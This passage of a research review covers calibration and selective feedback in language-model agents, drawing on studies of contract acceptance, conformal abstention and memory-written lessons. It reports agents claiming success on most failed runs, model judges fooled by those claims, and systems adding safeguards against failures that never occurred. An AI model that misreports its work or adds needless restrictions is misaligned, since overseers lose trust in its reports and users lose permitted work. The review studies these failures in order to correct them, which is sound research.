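This can take a long time. With *n* outcomes and a true success rate of *p*, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is 50%, and to get it down to 5 percentage points the agent then needs

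*n* = 0.25 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 385 outcomes.

If the agent attempts 5% of the tasks it would otherwise decline, it will have to go through about 7,700 of them to make 385 attempts. If 30% of those attempts succeed, and each success gains one point while each failure loses one, the agent loses 0.4 points per attempt on average, or 154 points in all.

A rougher estimate, with a margin of 10 points, takes only 97 outcomes, or about 1,940 declined tasks. To decide whether to lower its threshold, the agent needs to know only whether its success rate on these tasks is above or below break-even. If the true rate is 20%, ten attempts will produce fewer than five successes 97% of the time. The agent needs hundreds of outcomes only when the true rate is close to break-even, where a wrong decision loses little per task.

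The choice of which declined tasks to try also matters. An agent might succeed at 30% of declined tasks on average, but at 60% of those just below the threshold. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* therefore sets a lower limit and explores only between that limit and the threshold, which avoids trying tasks that are almost certain to fail.

### Weighting by the chance of acceptance

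Tasks the agent would normally decline are underrepresented in its record, so it has to give its random attempts at them extra weight. Suppose it is offered 1,000 tasks. It attempts all 400 above its threshold and succeeds at 300. It also attempts a random 30 of the other 600 (5%) and succeeds at 9. Its raw success rate is 309 out of 430, or 72%. But each of the 30 represents 20 tasks below the threshold, so the 9 successes should count as 180. The estimated success rate for all the offered tasks is then 480 out of 1,000, or 48%.

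This is *inverse-probability weighting*. If *q* is the probability with which the agent attempted a task, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

estimated success rate = (sum of *y*/*q* over attempted tasks) / (number of offered tasks).

A task that the agent has a 5% chance of attempting counts 20 times when the agent attempts it and not at all when it doesn't, so it counts once on average. That makes the estimate unbiased, as long as the agent sets and records each probability before it decides whether to attempt the task.

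However, a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate a lot. In the example, one more success among the 30 random attempts would raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, and those attempts alone give it a standard error of about 5 points. If the agent had attempted only 1% of the declined tasks, it would have had six outcomes, each counting 100 times.

The method also fails completely for tasks that the agent never attempts, because it would have to divide by zero. Courts can run into this problem because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note, some offenders may be ineligible for bail. Reweighting cannot show how those offenders would have behaved if released.

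### Setting a threshold with partial feedback

Recent methods combine random choice and weighting to adjust a threshold while the system is in use. Many come from *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that give a set of possible answers and guarantee how often the set contains the right one. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, consider a search system whose users can point out the right document only if it is among the results. Their method assumes the data come from a fixed distribution, while *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) allows the data to change.

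Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study a case closer to an agent that picks its tasks. A language model either answers a question or abstains, and users rate only the answers they get. For each question, the method draws a confidence threshold at random from a list of 1,000, favoring those that have worked well so far, then uses the result to update many thresholds at once. If the model answers with a confidence of 70% and is wrong, every threshold up to 70% would have allowed the same mistake. If the model abstains, every threshold above its confidence would also have made it abstain, but the method gets no information about the thresholds that would have let it answer. The method sometimes draws a low threshold, so it can discover that its usual one is too strict.

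In one test, a second model put 15,000 questions about a changing series of texts to GPT-5.4. The error rate among the questions GPT-5.4 answered fell steadily to about 11%, against a target of 10%. When it answered every question, the error rate was around 19%.

The guarantee applies to the whole stream of questions, and it tightens only gradually. In another test with the same target, Lee and colleagues mixed a harder and an easier set of questions. When 80% came from the harder set, GPT-5.4's error rate was 13.8% after 60,000 questions. Across the mixtures, error rates were roughly 16% to 21% on the harder questions and 5% to 7% on the easier ones. So an agent could meet its overall target and still be far too willing to attempt one kind of task.

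Some systems get no feedback on the cases they handle themselves. For example, an automated safety monitor might clear most messages alone and pass a few to a human, and only the human's cases get a reliable verdict. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, show that the monitor can still set its threshold by sending randomly chosen cases to the human. Over *T* cases it sends a fraction *T*^(−1/3), which is 10% of 1,000 cases or 1% of a million. The monitor has a target for coverage, which is how often its set of answers contains the right one, and the shortfall from that target shrinks at the same rate. They also prove that a cleverer way of choosing cases can't improve this guarantee in the worst case, though it may help if the cases follow a pattern.

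### Cheaper ways to get the missing outcomes

An agent can sometimes find out how a declined task would have gone without risking a real failure. A coding agent could spend some computing time trying to fix a declined bug in a separate copy of the program, run the tests, and then discard the result. If a colleague takes on the task, the agent can write down the answer it would have given and later compare it with the colleague's. Both methods can mislead the agent if the trial differs from the real task, for example because the tests miss a fault that users would notice.

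*Held-out tests* are past tasks with known outcomes that the agent wasn't trained on. They give hundreds of results quickly, but those results apply to current work only if the tasks are similar. An agent that does well on last year's bugs may struggle with this year's. A manager can also assign tasks to the agent at random without letting it decline, which produces the same evidence as random acceptance. Developers can train language-model agents on assigned tasks too.

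Random attempts are a bad idea when a failure does serious harm. If a success gains 1 point and a failure loses 50, an agent that makes 385 random attempts at tasks with a 30% success rate will lose more than 13,000 points on average. A hospital can't choose patients for risky surgery by lottery, and few people would want a court to release dangerous defendants to collect data. In such cases the agent may do best to keep a high threshold and admit that it doesn't know how the declined tasks would have gone. People who want to replace human decisions with an AI system face a similar limit. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for judging the new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

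### When only the chosen model gets feedback

A recent test with language models shows that it can matter a great deal whose results a system sees. In *MARGIN*, Armstrong (2026) studied a coordinator that asks several models the same question and decides how far to trust each answer. The coordinator tracks each model's stated confidence and success rate in three confidence bands, and uses the ratio between them to correct the model's later confidence estimates. If a model has been claiming 90% confidence but succeeding 60% of the time, the coordinator lowers a new claim of 90% to about 60%.

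Armstrong first gave the coordinator full feedback on nine models doing one set of tasks, then switched to another set. In one version, the coordinator still received feedback on whether every model's answer was right, while in the other it received this only for the model with the highest corrected confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error after the switch, in percentage points, across all the models' answers.

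| Change of tasks | Feedback on all models | Feedback on selected model only |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval to BigCodeBench (coding) | 13.0 | 46.5 |
| MBPP to BigCodeBench (coding) | 11.9 | 41.8 |
| Science questions to business questions | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| School mathematics to competition mathematics | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| HumanEval to the same tasks with stricter tests | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| MBPP to the same tasks with stricter tests | 3.1 | 4.9 |

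Limiting the feedback raised the error by 30 to 34 points when the models moved to BigCodeBench, a much harder set of coding tasks, and by about 6 points in two other cases. Limiting feedback made no clear difference when only the tests became stricter. Even limited feedback was better than none on BigCodeBench, where the models' uncorrected confidence had an error of 66.8 points.

The coordinator chose among models rather than tasks, but it faced a similar problem. Corrections learned from easier work left its estimates of the models' reliability far too high on BigCodeBench. It would pick the model it rated highest, see it fail and lower that model's rating slightly, but the other models kept their old ratings until it picked them.

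Much of the damage may have come from having less feedback, rather than from how the coordinator selected it. The coordinator saw about eight results per task with full feedback, but only one with limited feedback. Armstrong also tried a version with full feedback that learned from each result at an eighth of the usual rate. Its errors on the two coding changes were 47.1 and 43.8 points, close to those with limited feedback. This suggests that the coordinator was correcting its ratings, but too slowly for a test of 144 tasks. Armstrong didn't test whether checking a randomly chosen model on each task would have worked better.

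## What language-model agents learn from the tasks they accept

Language models are convenient for studying selective feedback because researchers can run a model on every task, including the ones it declined, and can start hundreds of identical copies from the same point. A model can learn from results by reading about them in its *context*, the text available to it as it works, which may include notes saved from earlier sessions. Its developers can also train it further on those results, which changes the model itself.

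### Nine contracts in a row

The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues tests the first way. They took the contracts from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks, and kept 271 that all of their models could solve and 193 that none could. Each sequence had nine contracts, which allows 512 patterns of solvable and unsolvable contracts, and every model went through one sequence for each pattern. Each contract therefore had a 50% chance of being solvable, regardless of the ones before it. A model that accepted every contract, or none, would make $0 on average, while one that accepted only the solvable contracts would average $4.50 per sequence.

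The instructions encouraged caution by warning the model that some contracts were very hard and that accepting a contract and failing it was a sign of overconfidence. Few agents at work get such a direct warning, so the experiment gave the model a better chance than most of avoiding overconfidence.

The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. All of them were still overconfident by the ninth contract, but they differed in how much their profits improved. The October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, hardly changed its estimates or choices, and its profits stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus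 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

### Why caution raised profits

Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting any better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Its AUROC did not improve, and its average confidence fell only a little. The arithmetic of the contracts explains how profits could still rise. Since half of the contracts are solvable,

average profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted).

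A model that accepts everything gets nothing from its ability to discriminate, because both shares are 100%. Suppose a model sorts 100 contracts like this:

| Confidence at first | Solvable | Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 15 |
| 80% | 20 | 35 |

Suppose also that the model is cautious and accepts only contracts it gives more than a 75% chance of success, although it would break even at 50%. It starts by accepting all 100 and earns nothing. After some failures, it lowers every estimate by 10 points. Its estimate for the second group drops to 70%, so it now accepts only the first group, succeeds at 30 of 45 contracts and earns $15. Its AUROC stays at 0.65. Its average confidence across all 100 contracts is now 74.5%, so it remains overconfident by almost 25 points.

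This matches what Barkan and colleagues observed. The models' choices closely followed a confidence threshold, and all the models were risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence could cause a large drop in acceptances. The models overrated their chances but also demanded better odds than the stakes required, and these two errors partly cancelled out. In the example, a model with the same lowered estimates but a threshold of 50% would keep accepting everything and earning nothing.

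Caution helps only up to a point. If the model in the example lowered its estimates by another 10 points, it would decline every contract and its profit would return to zero. To get closer to a perfect score, it would have to improve its discrimination, but nine contracts give it little to learn from because it sees at most eight results before its last decision, each from a different task.

Eight results should still be enough to lower an estimate that is far too high. If a model had an 85% chance of success on each contract, it would fail four or more of eight only about 2% of the time. How far its confidence should fall depends on how firmly it held its original estimate. Four successes in eight attempts would lower an 85% estimate to 69% if the model gave that estimate the weight of ten earlier attempts, but only to 82% if it gave it the weight of 100. So a model that was still somewhat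 overconfident by the ninth contract may have learned correctly from too little evidence. That explanation is less plausible for GPT-4.1, whose confidence barely changed.

### Did selective feedback cause the overconfidence?

Barkan and colleagues knew how every declined contract would have turned out, but they never told the models. After declining, a model received only a confirmation of its choice and its unchanged profit. Because the experiment had no comparison version that revealed the outcomes of declined contracts, it cannot show that self-selection caused the overconfidence.

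Other results suggest that much of the models' overconfidence had causes other than their choice of tasks. The models were already overconfident in a separate test on all 1,140 tasks, where they received no feedback and could not decline any task. And a model that accepts almost every contract gets almost full feedback, so missing outcomes can't explain why it fails to learn.

Selective feedback could still have slowed the correction in models that became choosier. In the example, the model succeeds at 67% of the contracts it accepts after lowering its estimates, while half of all contracts are solvable. If it also saw the results of the ones it declined, its record would pull its estimates further down. The same 512 sequences could test this if half of the copies learned how their declined contracts would have gone. (Armstrong's *MARGIN* made a comparison of this kind, but for a coordinator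 choosing among models.)

Kaddour and colleagues also found overconfidence in models that did not choose their tasks. They assigned 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding software problems, to three models from late 2025. A separate copy of each model, with no access to any results, estimated the chance of success either before the attempt or after reading the finished code.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after reading the code | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after reading the code |
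|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. This gap mostly reflects high estimates overall, rather than a specific inability to recognize failure. An agent that estimated 75% for every task would produce an even larger gap, with 100% and 0%.

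Reading the finished code seems to have made the models slightly worse at spotting failures, though the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the models' confidence. One model initially estimated a 45% chance of success on a task because the task would need an obscure setting in the Chromium browser. After reading a neat attempt, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the attempt had failed.

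A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much either. Before the attempts, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Asking the models to look for bugs cut the share of failures rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. It also made them disagree more often, and they were right more often when they agreed.

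Task descriptions probably contain useful information that the models' estimates leave out. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a task and reaches an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, a related but easier set. The predictor learned from the results of other tasks in the set, which the models in Kaddour and colleagues' study could not do.

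### Estimates partway through a task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents correct their overconfidence during a long task, when they can see how the work is going. They gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new confidence estimate after every action. All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

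Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence fell as an attempt progressed. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that read a quarter-finished attempt gave it a 58% chance of success on average. The average estimate fell to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters, below the actual success rate of 27%. But the estimates fell by similar amounts whether or not the attempt eventually succeeded. The two studies' results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked each agent about its own work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh copy to look for signs of confusion in work it had not done.

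In both studies, an agent's confidence midway through a task predicted the result poorly. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports the same for agents that search for information over many steps, and notes that they often abandon one line of search for another. An agent that is stuck may therefore be right to feel unsure, yet still succeed by changing its approach.

### Newer models

Most of these results are about a year old, which is a long time in this field. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models on a related judgement, how long a task will take them. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 tended to overestimate the time, whereas people usually underestimate it. An agent that is too pessimistic about its speed may still be overconfident about succeeding. The models also had no choice of tasks, so the study doesn't show what they would learn from tasks they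 accepted.

An agent's setup can affect its calibration. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents built on Qwen3.5 models four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. The agents were overconfident on average, but less so when they had more information about how to do the task. The researchers ran each setup five times, and in 42% of the setups the agent finished in some runs but not in others. An agent that draws a lesson from a single such run can easily mistake luck for skill, or skill for luck.

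### Good news about one's own choices

A model may interpret a result differently depending on whether it made the choice. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) tested this on Claude 1.3, an early model from 2023, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. The model played 96 rounds on slot machines that paid out either 25% or 75% of the time, and saw only the results of the machines it picked. Under the learning rates that best explained its choices, it moved its estimate of a machine 87% of the way toward a win, but only 10% of the way toward a loss. At these rates, its estimate for a machine that pays 25% of the time would average about 74%, however many rounds it played.

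When the researchers also showed the model the results of the machine it had not picked, the pattern reversed for that machine, and the model learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins. Overall, the model gave more weight to results that supported its choice. Full feedback therefore doesn't guarantee fair learning, because an agent may discount evidence that it should have accepted a task it declined. Full feedback still helped in this experiment, because by the end of a block the model was losing 0.02 points per round by picking the worse machine, compared with 0.07 when it saw only the results of its own choices.

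The bias disappeared when the instructions described someone else as playing the machines. People show much the same three patterns, though their learning is less uneven. Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to earn as much as possible in these games, and the networks developed the same biases. This fits Chambon and colleagues' suggestion that uneven learning can be beneficial.

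The size of the effect in Claude 1.3 is somewhat uncertain. The model never stated its estimates, so the researchers inferred them from its choices, and a habit of repeating earlier choices can look much like uneven learning. The evidence also comes from only one model, which is now very old.

### Lessons from a chance failure

Many agents now write themselves lessons after a task and read them before the next one. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested what happens when a sensible decision fails by chance. In a typical case, an agent must export data with one of two tools. One has succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60%). A scripted run uses the better tool, which fails with a temporary error. A model writes a lesson from this run, and a fresh session of the same model reads the lesson and chooses a tool for the next run. The new session also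 sees the full record, so it can check that the better tool is still far ahead.

The experiment covered 256 such cases and 11 models from 2026. It also included the opposite kind of luck, in which the scripted run used the worse tool but succeeded. The table shows how often the fresh session chose the worse tool.

| What the session had in memory | After the better tool failed by chance | After the worse tool succeeded by luck |
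|---|---|---|
| The lesson from that run | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| A lesson written as if the run had gone the other way | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Seeing the better tool fail and then reading the lesson led models to choose the worse tool, but neither did much harm alone. After seeing the failure, models with an irrelevant fact in memory instead of the lesson almost always kept the better tool. When models read the lesson after a run in which the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse one only 0.2% of the time. Nakayashiki did not test a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice.

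Some of these choices were defensible. In half of the cases, the record included no statement that failures were independent of each other, so it was reasonable to suspect that the better tool was still broken. The lesson raised the rate of bad choices by 18 percentage points in those cases, but by only about 4 points in the cases where the record included that statement.

After a chance failure, with the lesson in memory, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it. Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance" and did not show that the choice was wrong.

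The wording of the instructions for writing lessons probably matters. Nakayashiki used the instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system that has separate ones for successes and failures. After a failure, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent this in future, which assumes that something was wrong with the decision. In some of the lessons, the model recommended switching tools if an error came up during a run. In the next session, it switched before anything had gone wrong.

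Two changes to the instructions helped. Telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, with permission to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much. The experiment can't show whether an agent with these instructions would miss a real fault, because all the failures in it were bad luck. An agent that always blames bad luck would have the same problem as the overconfident manager who blames each failure on his employee.

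### How optimism and pessimism fit together

These two experiments seem to contradict each other. Claude 1.3 gave too much weight to its wins, while several of the 2026 models gave too much weight to a failure and none gave much weight to a lucky success. The models are three years apart, but the experiments also differed in ways that may explain the results.

Claude 1.3 had only a handful of results to estimate from, so each win could change its estimates a lot. Nakayashiki's models had hundreds of recorded runs, so a single success was unlikely to make the worse tool look good. They also had not chosen the tool themselves. They read that it "was used", which resembles the version of the slot machine game in which someone else played and the optimism disappeared. They were also asked how to prevent the same result in future, but only after a failure.

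The two errors could occur in the same agent. It might overrate the kinds of task it keeps attempting, because it learns more from its successes there, and give up other kinds after turning an unlucky failure into a written rule. The second error is a form of the hot stove effect, and a small risk can add up over many runs. Suppose a tool fails by chance in 15% of runs, and each failure has an 11.6% chance of making the agent abandon the tool for good. The agent would then have about an 83% chance of abandoning it within 100 runs. No one has tested this, and an agent that kept checking the full record might well start using the tool again.

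### When agents grade their own work

The agents described so far learned from accurate results, but many real agents have no test or examiner to check their work. They record their own opinion of how they did, and it is often wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, where they carry out everyday jobs in simulated apps and researchers can check the underlying database. Among agents that announced when they were done, 76% of failed runs ended with a claim of success. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models. False claims were more common on easier tasks, because agents claimed success after very little exploration.

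Suppose an agent succeeds at 50 of 100 tasks and recognizes every success, but also counts 76% of its failures as successes. Its own record will show 88 successes. If it then expects to succeed 88% of the time, it will look well calibrated against that record, although it is overconfident by 38 points. More experience won't correct this, because the agent misreads new failures in the same way.

Using another language model as a judge may not solve the problem. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, such judges took the agent's confident closing message as evidence that the job was done. Much simpler statistical classifiers reliably detected false successes, at least on the benchmark they were trained on.

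Nakayashiki reviews several other studies from 2026 that describe errors that grow once an agent has saved them. Asadolahi and colleagues found that agents that reward their own past attempts give inflated rewards to wrong ones and then reuse them. Dixit and colleagues found that an agent's reflections can repeat themselves and reinforce false beliefs. Chen and colleagues describe agents trapped by mistaken conclusions in their own notes. Wang and colleagues found that systems that improve an agent's surrounding software added safeguards against failures that had never happened, partly because the systems' instructions were written as if some failures had occurred.

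In each case, the agent later reads its own opinion as if it were evidence. A recruiter who remembers rejected applicants as unsuitable makes a similar mistake, but the agent has attempted the task and could have had a real result. If the agent saved its evidence, such as the output of a test, along with its conclusion, it could at least check that conclusion in a later session.

Agents can also judge themselves too harshly. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) showed agents feedback from a task, such as the outcome of an action, and then asked whether they had solved it. In tasks with several rounds, more than 44% of the judgements were underconfident. Ordinary training on task success hardly improved this, so the researchers added a reward for judging correctly.

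Training can also improve the lessons that agents write. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) had one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, attempt a few tasks in text-based games while another copy wrote advice based on the results. During training, the first copy repeated the same tasks with the new advice, and the second earned a reward if the results were good. The trained adviser did better than an untrained one on most kinds of task it had not seen before. The researchers measured success rates but did not measure whether the agent also became better at predicting them.

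### Training on the outcomes of assigned tasks

Developers can train an agent's confidence directly if they know how each attempt ended. Hathidara did this with Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent does household chores such as heating a mug and putting it away. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The outcome then served as the correct answer for every confidence estimate in that attempt.

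If *c* is the confidence and *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, one version of the reward for a step was

1 − (*c* − *Y*)² + 0.1 × 4*c*(1 − *c*) + 0.2 for stating the confidence in the right format.

The first part turns the Brier score into a reward. In a failed attempt, a step with 80% confidence earns 0.36 points and a step with 20% confidence earns 0.96. The agent made six attempts at each task, and training reinforced whatever earned more than the average of the six. Success at the task earned a separate reward, so the agent couldn't rely on giving up and correctly predicting failure.

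The middle part is a bonus for staying away from 0% and 100%, so truthful reports don't quite maximize the expected reward. An agent with a true chance of *p* does best by reporting (2*p* + 0.4)/2.8, which is about 19% when the true chance is 6%. Two of the four versions that Hathidara tried instead gave a bonus for confidence that differed from the group's average.

Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across the four trained versions, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. Most of this drop came from learning how rarely it succeeds. About 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, but the agent's confidence averaged 48% before training and between 8% and 16% after. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained versions scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so they matched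 this constant guess or beat it modestly.

Discrimination also improved, though less. Over the first three steps of an attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. This figure combines two abilities, telling hard tasks from easy ones and telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. When Hathidara separated them, the improvement was mostly in recognizing hard tasks. The agent showed no detectable improvement in telling good attempts from bad ones in ALFWorld, though it did improve at this early in each attempt when Hathidara trained it on another game, TextWorld.

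An agent that picks its tasks mainly needs to recognize the hard ones early. After a few steps, the untrained agent could already rank tasks fairly well. If it had kept only the half it was most confident about then, it would have succeeded at 36% of them, compared with 20% overall. Training did not raise the 36% figure. But on the first step, the untrained agent's most likely answer was 50% for every task in a sample of 64, while the trained versions had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. Training helped most when an agent has to accept or decline a task before doing much work on it.

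The agent could not decline tasks during training, so it saw results even for those it would have thought hopeless. An agent at work lacks these results, which accepting tasks at random would also provide. Hathidara did not train a second agent only on accepted tasks, so the study doesn't show how much assigning tasks contributed. The study also used small models from 2024, and stronger models may gain more or less.

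Training an agent to decline is risky if the examples are all impossible tasks. In an example from *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), an agent is asked to recover eleven records. It should report that the task is impossible if only five ever existed, but go ahead if all eleven can be found. The researchers searched for better versions of the software around the model without retraining the model itself. When they chose versions based only on how well the agents handled impossible tasks, the agents sometimes got less done on possible ones.
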